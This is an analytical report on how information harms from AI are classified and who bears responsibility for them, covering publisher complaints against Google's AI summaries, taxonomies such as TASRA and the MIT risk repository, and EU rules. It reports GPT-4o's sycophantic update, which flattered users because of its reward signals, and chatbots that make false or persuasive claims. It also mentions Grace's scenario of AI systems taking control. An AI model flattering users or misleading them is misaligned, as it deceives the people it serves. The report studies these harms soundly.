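Regulators have so far treated the issue as a question about one powerful company. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had breached competition rules by using publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI. In February 2026 the European Publishers Council filed a complaint against Google (Greatreporter, *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google*, 2026). The council argued that publishers can't keep their content out of Google's AI summaries without losing visibility in search, and that small, regional and specialist publishers would be the first to close. Its chairman warned that the damage would be "structural and irreversible", although the complaint names one company as the cause.

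Google replied that the Commission's case "risks stifling innovation" (Jeffrey, *EU probes Google for "illegally" scraping the web*). The investigation has no deadline, and a fine could reach 10% of Google's annual global revenue. In the summer of 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). The case was still open at the end of October, when five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the summaries' launch in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). In July 2026 the EU separately fined Google for favouring its own services in search, but that decision did not cover AI Overviews.

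The UK has gone further. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimates that Google handles more than 90% of British searches, and in October 2025 it gave the company "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules for it. On 3 June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features and the fine-tuning of AI models while staying in ordinary search results. Google must also credit publishers with clear links. Mann (2026), in *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*, reports that the company has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes. The CMA expects important parts of the controls to reach publishers well before then.

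The opt-out leaves each publisher in much the same position as the lone abstainer in the toy example. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still show a summary based on other sites, so the reader still has no need to click, and the newspaper loses any visits the summary's links would have brought. Agarwal and Sen found that those links accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in their data, and they conclude that a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic either way.

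Publishers could have more effect by withdrawing together. If most of the good ones did, the summaries would get worse, and Google would have a reason to pay them. Until it paid, its users would get answers based on the remaining sources, which could include a larger share of propaganda.

Türkiye's competition board also has doubts about opt-outs. When it imposed interim measures on Google on 8 October 2026, it reasoned that publishers who don't use an opt-out have not necessarily made a free choice, according to BASEAK's *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026). Agarwal and Sen want regulators to consider the design of the results page, for instance by requiring much more prominent links. Like the redesign in the toy example, this would change every search at once. The CMA's requirement on links is a modest step in this direction, and the regulator says it may introduce further measures to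 ensure a fair exchange of value.

These cases can proceed only because Google is so large. The EU rule the publishers invoke prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and the CMA can set such rules only for companies with strategic market status. If ten search engines each had a tenth of the market and showed the same summaries, publishers could lose just as many readers, but neither the EU rule nor the CMA's power would readily apply to any of them.

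Other measures aim to reduce Google's dominance. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must share search data with rival services, including AI assistants that search the web. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed. If the shared data helps rivals grow, they may well show summaries of their own. The loss of readers would then become more structural, and a rule for one company would no longer prevent most of it.

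## The same cases under other classifications

Most of the five kinds of information harm have at least two versions, which often belong under different labels. The table gives the answers to the three questions about intent, the system's behaviour and the single-actor test.

| Kind of harm | Who intended it? | Did the system do what its developer wanted? | Could one actor have prevented most of it? |
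|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | The propagandist, though perhaps without chatbots in mind | It wrote well, but for people its developer bans; planted stories led it to false answers | One campaign, yes; the next firm or the next gap in news coverage, no |
| Unwanted errors | Nobody, though companies knowingly accept wrong answers about the news | No | The flattering update, yes; news errors, only in each company's own product |
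| Tuned persuasion | Nobody aimed at falsehoods, but a campaign may accept them | It persuaded as intended and also made false claims | Yes, unless rivals are doing the same |
| Political slant | The state, in censored models; nobody, when the lean came from training | Yes for censorship, no for the lean | The Chinese state could; a company can change only its own model |
| Ordinary use | Nobody | Yes | Google could for its own summaries; nobody could for writing that grows more alike |

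Several parties contributed to every harm in the table, and their motives were mixed. A campaign wants votes, OpenAI wanted answers that users liked, and DeepSeek's engineers may only want to keep their product legal. Someone had also warned of most of the harms beforehand. Researchers predicted cheaper propaganda in 2023, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the update, and the BBC had published error rates before the larger European study. The loss of readers to AI summaries is a partial exception, because the randomised experiment came two years after Google launched the summaries.

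The cases differ most in whether anybody wanted the harm and in how many parties would have to change to stop it. Two harms of the same kind can differ more than two harms of different kinds. For example, wrong answers about the news are more like a political lean that a developer has measured and kept than like the GPT-4o update, because with both the wrong answers and the lean, the company knows about the harm and carries on. A classification would improve on the three-way split if it grouped harms by what people knew as well as by what they wanted.

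### Critch and Russell's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI in a format borrowed from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers list every way a failure could come about. The reader starts with a harm and answers yes-or-no questions until an answer determines its type.

The tree first splits harms by whether a single group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is a "diffusion of responsibility", which is close to structural risk. If there is such a group, the category depends on what it expected and intended. If it didn't expect the technology to have a major impact on society, the harm is "bigger than expected", as when people find an unforeseen use for a research prototype. If it expected a major impact but no substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected". If it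 foresaw a substantial risk but didn't intend harm, the category is "willful indifference". If it intended harm, the category is weaponization, by criminals or by a state.

Critch and Russell list misinformation as an example of willful indifference, alongside pollution, resource depletion, mental illness and injustice. In this category, creators allow harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence. The split into misuse, accident and structural risk has no equivalent category. On the fault ladder, willful indifference would cover known side effects and recklessness.

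The next table follows the cases down the tree, assuming that each harm is large enough to count as societal.

| Case | Who counts as the creator | Where the case ends | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five | OpenAI | Willful indifference | OpenAI expects such abuse but doesn't want it |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Worse than expected | OpenAI saw no substantial risk in the update |
| Wrong answers about the news | Each assistant's developer | Willful indifference | The developers know about the errors |
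| A campaign's chatbot | The campaign, if it did the tuning | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Whether staff saw the accuracy figures |
| Censored Chinese model | DeepSeek, or the state behind the rules | Willful indifference, or state weaponization | Whether the state counts as a creator |
| Political lean from training | The developer | Worse than expected, then willful indifference | When the developer measured the lean |
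| Google's summaries | Google | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Whether Google expects the lost clicks to do serious harm |
| Writing that grows more alike | Many developers | Diffusion of responsibility | No single group made the technology |

The tree classifies unwanted errors better than the word "accident" does, because it separates the update from the daily errors. A fictional story in *TASRA*, published two years before the update, resembles it. In the story, an email assistant learns from positive feedback, which it receives whenever a user sends one of its suggested replies. Users send more of these replies when the assistant has made them nervous about offending people, so over several years it makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful. The company later wishes it had asked users how they felt as well as measuring how much they used the product.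 Critch and Russell classify the story as "worse than expected".

In their story about willful indifference, a company also tests its product on users. Its automated A/B tests show that it gains users when the product makes them create problems for each other that only the company can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit then finds no fault because nobody can interpret the testing system. OpenAI also trusted an A/B test, but began to reverse its update within days.

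High Five fits the tree badly. The tree's questions place OpenAI, which banned the propagandists, under willful indifference and leave out the marketing firm that ran the campaign. Critch and Russell do discuss people who repurpose somebody else's system, for example by using a delivery drone's software to carry explosives. A firm that retrained an open-weight model to write propaganda could be included on that basis, but High Five's operators only typed requests. The Pravda network's operators fit even less well, since they created web pages rather than an AI system. High Five might never enter the tree anyway, because its comments reached hardly anyone.

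Willful indifference is also a very broad category. None of the questions concerns precautions, so a developer that expects errors, publishes its error rate and works to reduce it gets the same label as one that expects errors and does nothing. A company can get a worse label by checking its product. If the product leans politically, the lean is "worse than expected" until the company measures it, and willful indifference if the company then keeps it.

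*TASRA*'s most helpful idea about harms from ordinary use is that the right advice can depend on how many people receive it. If a chatbot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, they get a relaxing walk, but if a million copies give the same advice, the park is terribly crowded. Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems to adjust their behavior to the number of copies in use, a property they call scope sensitivity. The same applies to a language model that suggests plots to novelists.

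If one company supplied nearly all the writers and hadn't foreseen the result, this sameness would be classified as "bigger than expected". With ten suppliers, it would probably count as diffusion of responsibility, and what the companies had known wouldn't affect the classification, even if all ten had read the research.

Critch and Russell say that a classification needs to do more than cover every case. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but would not be useful. A scheme is useful, they argue, if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Their category of willful indifference meets this standard for news errors. The remedy they propose is to examine companies continually for their products' effects on people, as regulators do with food and drugs, and to require systems that auditors can interpret. This differs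 from asking engineers to fix a fault, and is close to the regular published measurements the EBU and BBC call for.

### Cause and subject in the MIT repository

*The AI risk repository* classifies each risk twice, by cause and by subject, instead of forcing everything into one sequence of questions. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The cause codes cover entity, intent and timing, and the entity can be a human, an AI system or "other". The subject codes cover seven domains and 24 subdomains. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 5% of all risks, and the malicious actors and misuse domain has 16%.

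The subject codes are meant to describe harms rather than their causes, but the border between the misinformation and malicious use domains depends on intent. A system's inadvertent false answer goes under misinformation, while a deliberate disinformation campaign goes under malicious use. The table gives figures for the subdomains closest to the five kinds of case. Its last two columns show how often the source documents attributed the risk to an AI system and how often they presented it as intentional.

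| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Documents that mention it | AI system as the cause | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | 87% | 9% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | 16% | 36% | 5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | 11% | 89% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 37% | 6% | 82% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | 32% | 35% | 35% |

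Writers on AI risk mostly attribute false answers to the AI system and disinformation to people. For news errors, this leaves out the companies that decided to release assistants with known error rates. The repository's codes can't correct this, because "human" covers the developer, the deployer and the user alike.

*The AI risk repository* adds to the confusion by defining an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, wrong answers about the news are intentional, since the companies expect them. But the coders recorded each risk as its original author had presented it and did not infer intent. The 9% in the table therefore reflects how writers describe false answers and is weak evidence of what companies know.

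Structural causes have no code of their own. The researchers developed the causal codes from a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy that listed the environment as a separate source of danger. They moved the environment into "other", together with risks whose cause the original author had left unclear. As a result, more than half of the risks about a polluted information ecosystem are coded "other" for intent, and 41% are coded "other" for cause.

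The five kinds of case fall under several different subject codes. The repository's description of misinformation mentions training that encourages sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update would probably go there. Text planted in training data could count as an attack on an AI system's security. A chatbot owner's hidden political slant might come under the centralisation of power, a category that covers the risk that a few controlling companies could build in their own narrow perspectives. Writing that grows more alike belongs with the devaluation of human effort, which includes the homogenisation of culture. The 5% for misinformation is therefore far too low as a measure of concern about information harm.

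The repository cites, under "competitive dynamics", a subdomain about AI races, Critch and Russell's sentence about misinformation as a side effect of profit. Its tables list no risk from their paper in the misinformation domain. Either placement is defensible, since the sentence concerns both a company's incentives and the falsehoods, but a reader searching the database for misinformation would miss it.

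The repository is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to who is to blame. A product team could go through the 24 subdomains before a launch and notice that it had tested for disinformation but never for overreliance. *The AI risk repository* also suggests that regulators use training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI systems. Under that advice, regulators would apply technical standards to false answers, even though people decided to release the assistants.

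### Whose values the outcome expresses

Harms can also be sorted by who wanted them. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) begins with three common labels for AI disasters. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if the people in power did not want it but it happened through error. Grace then argues that the labels become less helpful when applied to specific scenarios.

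Grace's example is Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his company thrive. He suspects that if many people buy such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably won't hesitate, just as firms don't hesitate to use petrol vehicles. If the systems eventually took over and spent the universe's resources on keeping 21st-century businesses going, the outcome would look like misalignment, because the systems' strange values had prevailed. It would also look like misuse, because people like Bob chose it knowingly. And it might have been an accident on the part of the technology's makers, or of legislators, who let the decision fall to Bob. Grace considers this a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy rather than an odd exception.

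Google's summaries and the other harms from ordinary use resemble Bob's case. The woman who reads a summary about her sore knee gets what she wants, and the harm falls on other people's websites and on later readers. But Bob suspects where his choice will lead, and she probably doesn't, so "misuse" fits her much less well. It doesn't fit Bob perfectly either, because Grace's definition requires people to want the bad outcome, and Bob only prefers his business to preventing it. On the fault ladder, his choice is closer to a known side effect.

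Asking whose values an outcome expresses is most revealing for political slant. When an owner secretly trains a chatbot to share his politics, the answers express his values, as he intended. A lean that comes from post-training may express the values of the people who rated the answers, though none of them set out to influence anybody. Neither the three-way split nor a simple search for a culprit captures the possibility that someone's values shape what millions of people read without that person wanting it.

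Grace mentions an AI system's own values, which are hard to identify in today's chatbots. OpenAI, for example, attributed GPT-4o's flattery to its reward signals. Outsiders also usually know too little to apply Grace's question to every party. The question is most practical for asking who let whom decide, such as why a campaign gets to choose how accurate its chatbot should be.

### What happens when people apply the labels

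People who compile statistics have to choose one label for each case. The AI Incident Database collects news reports about harm from AI, and in January 2025 it contained 869 incidents. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, researchers had GPT-4o sort these incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains. GPT-4o classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept a label if it came up at least twice. More than 22% of the incidents were labeled malicious use and 13% misinformation.

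Neither figure shows how many incidents left people misinformed. One incident under malicious use was a deepfake in which an American congressman appeared to endorse military support for a Taiwanese political party. Anyone who believed it was misinformed, but the 13% doesn't include the case. Fraud and targeted manipulation, which made up 15% of all incidents, also work mainly by deceiving people.

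Harms from ordinary use rarely appear among the incidents. Overreliance and loss of human agency account for 2% of incidents, compared with 7% of the risks that researchers had written about. Socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 4%, compared with 18%. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* suggests that systemic harms take longer to develop and are less likely to make the news. For example, a novelist getting the same plot as hundreds of others would not make the news. Incident counts may therefore overstate the share of AI harm that comes from misuse and accident.

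Labels are useful for statistics only if different people would choose the same ones. The same researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those that people had assigned by hand in an earlier version of the MIT repository, and the two agreed 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If both sides used the seven domains in proportion to their sizes in the current repository, *c* would be about 0.17 and κ about 0.8. This rough estimate suggests that the domains are clear enough for most risks.

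The disagreements matter more here, because most were in domains where information harms are often placed. GPT-4o put 32 of the disputed risks under malicious use, 26 under misinformation and 22 under AI system safety. The researchers argue that these were not necessarily errors, since the domains overlap. One disputed risk mentioned false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o filed it under misinformation, and the human coder filed it under discrimination.

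The researchers reviewed GPT-4o's labels for a different set of risks, reported by developers, and found fewer than 1% misclassified. That is a much easier test, because a reviewer only has to accept that a label is reasonable. Because the domains overlap, a risk can have two or three reasonable labels, so a high approval rate doesn't show that a second person would have picked the same one. *The AI risk repository* states that nobody has yet formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with its codes. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with colleagues where relevant.

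Allowing more than one label would help with cases that fit several categories. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares AI ethics and AI safety research, one researcher assigned up to three categories to each of 3,555 papers, first using only the categories of the paper's own field and then using a combined list from both fields. A paper on chatbot propaganda could therefore count under both malicious use and misinformation, though the labels still depended on one person's reading of titles and abstracts.

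According to the comparison, ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers have mainly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. Both worry about transparency and weak governance. If a persuasive chatbot misled voters, an ethics researcher might start with those voters and a safety researcher with the model's ability to persuade. They may seldom find out that they are studying the same harm. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* classifies 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field, although some of these may be technical papers that had no reason to mention it.

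### The case for three short labels

The three-way split is easier to use than these alternatives. Each label can be explained in a sentence, and many people in AI policy already know the labels or similar ones, such as the headings of the *International AI Safety Report*. Each label also points to a different remedy, whereas the MIT repository's codes for cause are much less specific about remedies, and Grace doesn't offer a remedy for Bob. People can also treat the labels as starting points, especially if structure is a perspective on any harm and not a separate category.

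The split also requires fewer facts. On the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff could start undoing it once they knew the model was behaving in a way nobody wanted. Placing the update in Critch and Russell's tree requires knowing what OpenAI had expected before the release, and outsiders learned most of that from the company's second post. Intent to deceive is often easier to establish from outside. For example, publishing articles under the names of seven invented journalists shows that intent, regardless of what the operators' files contain.

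The split works worst for harms that a company expects and tolerates. Classifying wrong answers about the news as accidents leads to better engineering, which has already improved some assistants, but it doesn't lead anyone to question the error rate a company accepts. Classifying them as willful indifference does, but to apply that label a regulator would need test results, staff warnings and records of release decisions, all of which the company holds. The finer label is therefore most useful where the law can make a company disclose what it knew.

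## Who is responsible under each label

A label for an information harm also suggests who is responsible for it, but "responsible" can mean either deserving blame for what happened or having a duty to do something about it. An arsonist deserves the blame for a fire, while the fire brigade has the duty to put it out. Blame and duty often fall to different parties in information harms too. The marketing firm behind High Five deserved the blame for its fake comments, but only OpenAI could close the firm's ChatGPT accounts.

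### What each label assumes

When a harm is classed as misuse, the blame falls on the person who intended it. That person is unlikely to cooperate, so prevention falls to whoever controls access to the tool. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people worried about misuse look to biotechnology for lessons and had begun to discuss reviewing AI research before publication, to keep dangerous methods from people who would abuse them. With chatbots, the usual measures are refusing requests, banning accounts and withholding a model's weights.

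The accident label makes the developer responsible for any carelessness and for repairing the system. People can easily overlook the deployer. For example, a newspaper that puts a licensed assistant on its site chose the product and wrote its instructions, but a reader who calls a wrong answer an "AI error" will probably think of the company that trained the model.

Under the structural risk label, nobody in particular is to blame, and legislatures, regulators and courts are responsible for addressing the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that this is difficult. A collective rule needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, a technical way to monitor compliance and the political means to punish those who break it. One of their hopeful examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone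 layer. Those governments could name the chemicals and count the tonnes, but nobody has a comparable measure of how varied a country's novels should be.

| Label | Who gets the blame | Who gets the work | Who tends to escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The person who meant harm | Whoever controls access to the tool | A developer who made abuse easy |
| Accident | The developer, if it was careless | The developer | The deployer who chose the product |
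| Structural risk | Nobody in particular | Legislators, regulators, industry bodies | A company large enough to fix most of the harm alone |

These are only defaults, and the dispute over the word "accident" showed that people can attach plenty of blame to an accident. Even when a label puts the blame in the right place, it can leave out people who could reduce the harm. The operators of the Pravda network deserve the blame for their fabricated stories. But a government that spent all its effort on sanctions would neglect the developers who rank sources and the newsrooms that could fill the gaps in coverage, although both can do more to stop a chatbot from repeating the stories.

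### The labels companies prefer

Companies rarely use these three terms about their own cases, but their statements usually imply one of them. OpenAI's reports on influence operations, for example, describe operators who broke its rules and present OpenAI as the investigator, which implies misuse. That label is fair because the operators meant to deceive, but it draws attention to the accounts OpenAI banned and away from the fact that its model wrote the comments.

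xAI's explanation of Grok's remarks about South Africa implied misuse by an insider, since the company said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation. That moves the blame from the company to one person. It doesn't explain why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval. xAI did promise further checks on such changes, so it accepted a duty while placing the blame elsewhere.

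OpenAI described what happened with GPT-4o as an accident, but that label favoured the company less after its second post set out the decisions it had made. Its researchers gave a structural explanation for invented answers, attributing them to the way the industry scores its tests. Even if they are right, this explanation makes a fault in each company's product everyone's responsibility to fix, so any developer can wait for the others to act.

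Google disputed the harm to publishers from clicks lost to its summaries, so it had no need to label that harm as misuse, accident or structural risk. The publishers' council called the damage "structural", but apparently meant that it was lasting.

Most of these labels favour the company that chose them, but that doesn't make them false. It helps to ask what the company would have to do under a different label. For example, if developers accepted that wrong answers about the news are a known side effect, they would have to state how many they tolerate and why.

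### The problem of many hands

When blame is hard to assign, the usual reason is that several people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

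Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether her act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats the official who objected the same as the one who pushed the decision through. Among the common excuses he examined was "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which he argued doesn't remove a person's responsibility for what she did.

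The title of OpenAI's second post on sycophancy, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributes the failure to a group. On Thompson's approach, that "we" includes people in very different positions. An engineer who added users' ratings to the training had seen a change that looked beneficial by itself. A tester who said that something felt off had at least raised a doubt. Whoever approved the launch had both the good numbers and the doubt, and bears more responsibility than the engineer or the tester. Outsiders can't tell who held these positions.

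The approach works less well when harm comes from ordinary use by millions of people who don't know each other. A novelist who accepts a plot from a chatbot contributes to the sameness of novels, but she doesn't know what other novelists accepted, and that excuses her and nearly everyone like her. Staff who design a search page after seeing evidence of what the design does don't have that excuse.

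In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argued that officials should answer for how they design their organisations as well as for particular decisions. The same argument applies to the people who decide what a supplier measures. If nobody at the supplier is in charge of checking whether a million users get the same five plots, nobody there will know enough to be at fault, but that ignorance results from a decision about how to organise the work.

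### Whether machines create a gap

Learning machines also make responsibility hard to assign. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that neither could fairly be held responsible, and he saw no traditional way to assign the responsibility. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

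Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on how much a person has to predict. A company that has read the tests knows that some questions will produce invented quotations, though no developer can tell which ones. Blame usually requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm. Someone who keeps a tiger in a garden, for example, can be blamed for an attack without having known which neighbour it would bite. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, there is no gap for wrong answers about the news. Matthias has a better case when the kind of harm is a surprise, as when reward models trained only on truthfulness turned out to lean left. Once someone has measured that lean, developers can foresee it and the gap closes.

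Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with machines. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people make as they develop a technology. On her view, a company that predicts a gap is partly predicting the results of its own choices.

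In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, in public officials' ability to answer for theirs, and in people's readiness to prevent future harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. A company could compensate everyone its chatbot injured and still be unable to explain the chatbot's harmful answers, or have no employee whose job is to prevent the next injury.

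### Harms too small to notice

Responsibility for ordinary use is hard to assign because each contribution may be too small to count as harm. Derek Parfit's best-known example of this, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim could notice the effect of a single press, so each torturer can truthfully say that nobody would have felt better if he had stopped, but together the presses cause severe pain.

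Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also thought it was a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very many people. If a use of a chatbot benefits its user by *b* and harms each of *N* people by a small amount *c*, it does more harm than good whenever *N* × *c* is greater than *b*. In the earlier example with 1,000 users, *b* was 1 and *c* was 0.003, so the total harm was 3. If *c* were 0.0005, the total harm would be 0.5 and the same use would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the real value of *c* for a search summary.

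Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubts that imperceptible effects can add up to severe harm. He argues that at some point one more act must make a noticeable difference, and each person has a small chance of performing that act. Some information harms have such thresholds. A local newspaper can lose readers for years and then close in the month when its income no longer covers the rent, so only a few of the missing clicks determine whether it closes.

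However, Parfit's argument doesn't make most chatbot users wrongdoers. In the version that applies to the torturers, each person knows that if enough people act as he does, they will cause suffering, and he believes that enough people will. The woman who reads a summary about her sore knee has no such knowledge or belief. She also gets something valuable from the summary, while the torturers get nothing valuable from what they do. A reader who has studied the research on lost clicks knows more, but it seems harsh to say that she does wrong each time she reads a summary, especially since refusing would help nobody much.

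### A duty without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a way to give such people a duty without accusing them. Her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) begins with an invented case. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She needs to live near her work and her children's school, and she buys a car to widen her search. She then can't afford the three months' rent the next landlord wants as a deposit. She and her children face homelessness, although no landlord or official broke the law and most treated her decently.

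Young thought that looking for a culprit fails in such cases. Under what she called the social connection model, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. Individuals can still be blamed for specific wrongs, so a landlord who had cheated Sandy would be liable for that.

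Young also suggested four considerations for deciding what a particular person should do: how much power they have over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. These apply to the spread of AI summaries roughly as follows.

| Party | Power over the outcome | Benefit from the present arrangement | Interest in change | Ability to act together |
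|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Large, through the design of its results page | Keeps people on its pages | Weak, until its sources decline | Needs nobody's agreement |
| Publishers | Small one by one | Little | Strong | Some, through their associations |
| Volunteers at Wikipedia | Small | Little | Strong | Considerable, since they are already organised |
| Someone who searches | Almost none | A quick answer | Real, but she may not know it | Almost none |

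Young's view fits ordinary use better than blame does. The woman with the sore knee has done nothing wrong, but she is part of the arrangement, and could reasonably do her share by supporting a library or a rule about links. The view also gives publishers some responsibility even though they are the injured party, which some people will find unfair. Young accepted this because victims often understand a structure best and have the strongest reason to change it.

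But a duty that everybody shares is easy to leave to others. Young's considerations give some parties stronger reasons to act than others, but they don't give anyone a deadline. Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to the book: if a person has a duty to act and does nothing as time passes, surely she is now to blame for that. Young wanted to keep guilt out of the matter, but if Nussbaum is right, a person can neglect such a duty without blame only for a while.

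One possible rule is that whoever could reduce the harm even if nobody followed should act first. Young doesn't propose this rule, but it fits the weight she gives to power. A reader or a newspaper that withdraws alone changes almost nothing. In the example with 1,000 users, the supplier with 900 of them could remove 60% of the harm by acting alone. By this rule, Google should act first on its own summaries, whatever responsibilities the others also have.

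When AI makes people's writing more alike, no party meets the conditions for responsibility. One party can still take a smaller step that helps even if no one else acts. For example, a developer could publish how often its model gives different people the same plot. Fewer parties could then claim they didn't know about the problem.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids the question of blame and assigns duties by role. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and brings it to the EU market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. "Provider" therefore covers most of what this report calls developers,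 as well as a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and offers it under its own name.

Article 50 divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then have until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

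Because the duties depend on the role, similar falsehoods can have different legal results. A marketing firm that publishes a deepfake of a minister is a deployer and must label it. Someone who makes the same deepfake at home and posts it for personal reasons isn't a deployer, even if she intends more harm than the firm does. She has no duty under the Act, though she may have one under other laws, and the provider still has to mark the file.

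Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so a campaign that repurposes a general chatbot to win votes becomes a provider. A campaign that builds its chatbot on an open-weight model is a provider under the ordinary definition.

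The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the amendments of July 2026, this explicitly includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes where relevant. For a persuasive chatbot, the most useful information would be its rate of false claims, and a campaign that had received that figure could no longer claim ignorance. The duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that bans political campaigning in its terms could therefore avoid this duty, and the ban could also protect voters.

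Someone who retrains a general-purpose model may become the provider of the *model*, a role with its own duties. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand persuasive conversations would use far less. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the guidelines nor the Act settles who must make sure that such smaller modifications comply. This gap may matter, because modest retraining in the persuasion experiments changed how persuasive a model was and how many of its claims were accurate.

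People who run a high-risk system without changing it keep the deployer's duties. As the text stood in May 2026, the European Commission's *Article 26* required them to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the updated copy of *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes elections, so they will not yet apply during the French presidential election due in spring 2027.

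The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can request documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

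Those powers could reveal what a company knew before a release, but only in connection with a duty that the Act imposes. Developers of the most capable models have to assess harmful manipulation if they follow the Code of Practice, and Article 5 bans some manipulative systems. No article sets a tolerable rate of wrong answers about the news or requires a company to keep its chatbot politically balanced. The national authorities also share the work on transparency with the AI Office, which handles a chatbot when one company provides both the model and the system, or when the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine. A national authority would normally handle a newspaper's licensed assistant.

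### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Compensation follows different rules. The EU's new law on defective products, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, and its introductory recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

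An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anybody was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A careful manufacturer therefore pays as much as a reckless one. The recitals justify liability without fault as the fair way to share the risks of modern production.

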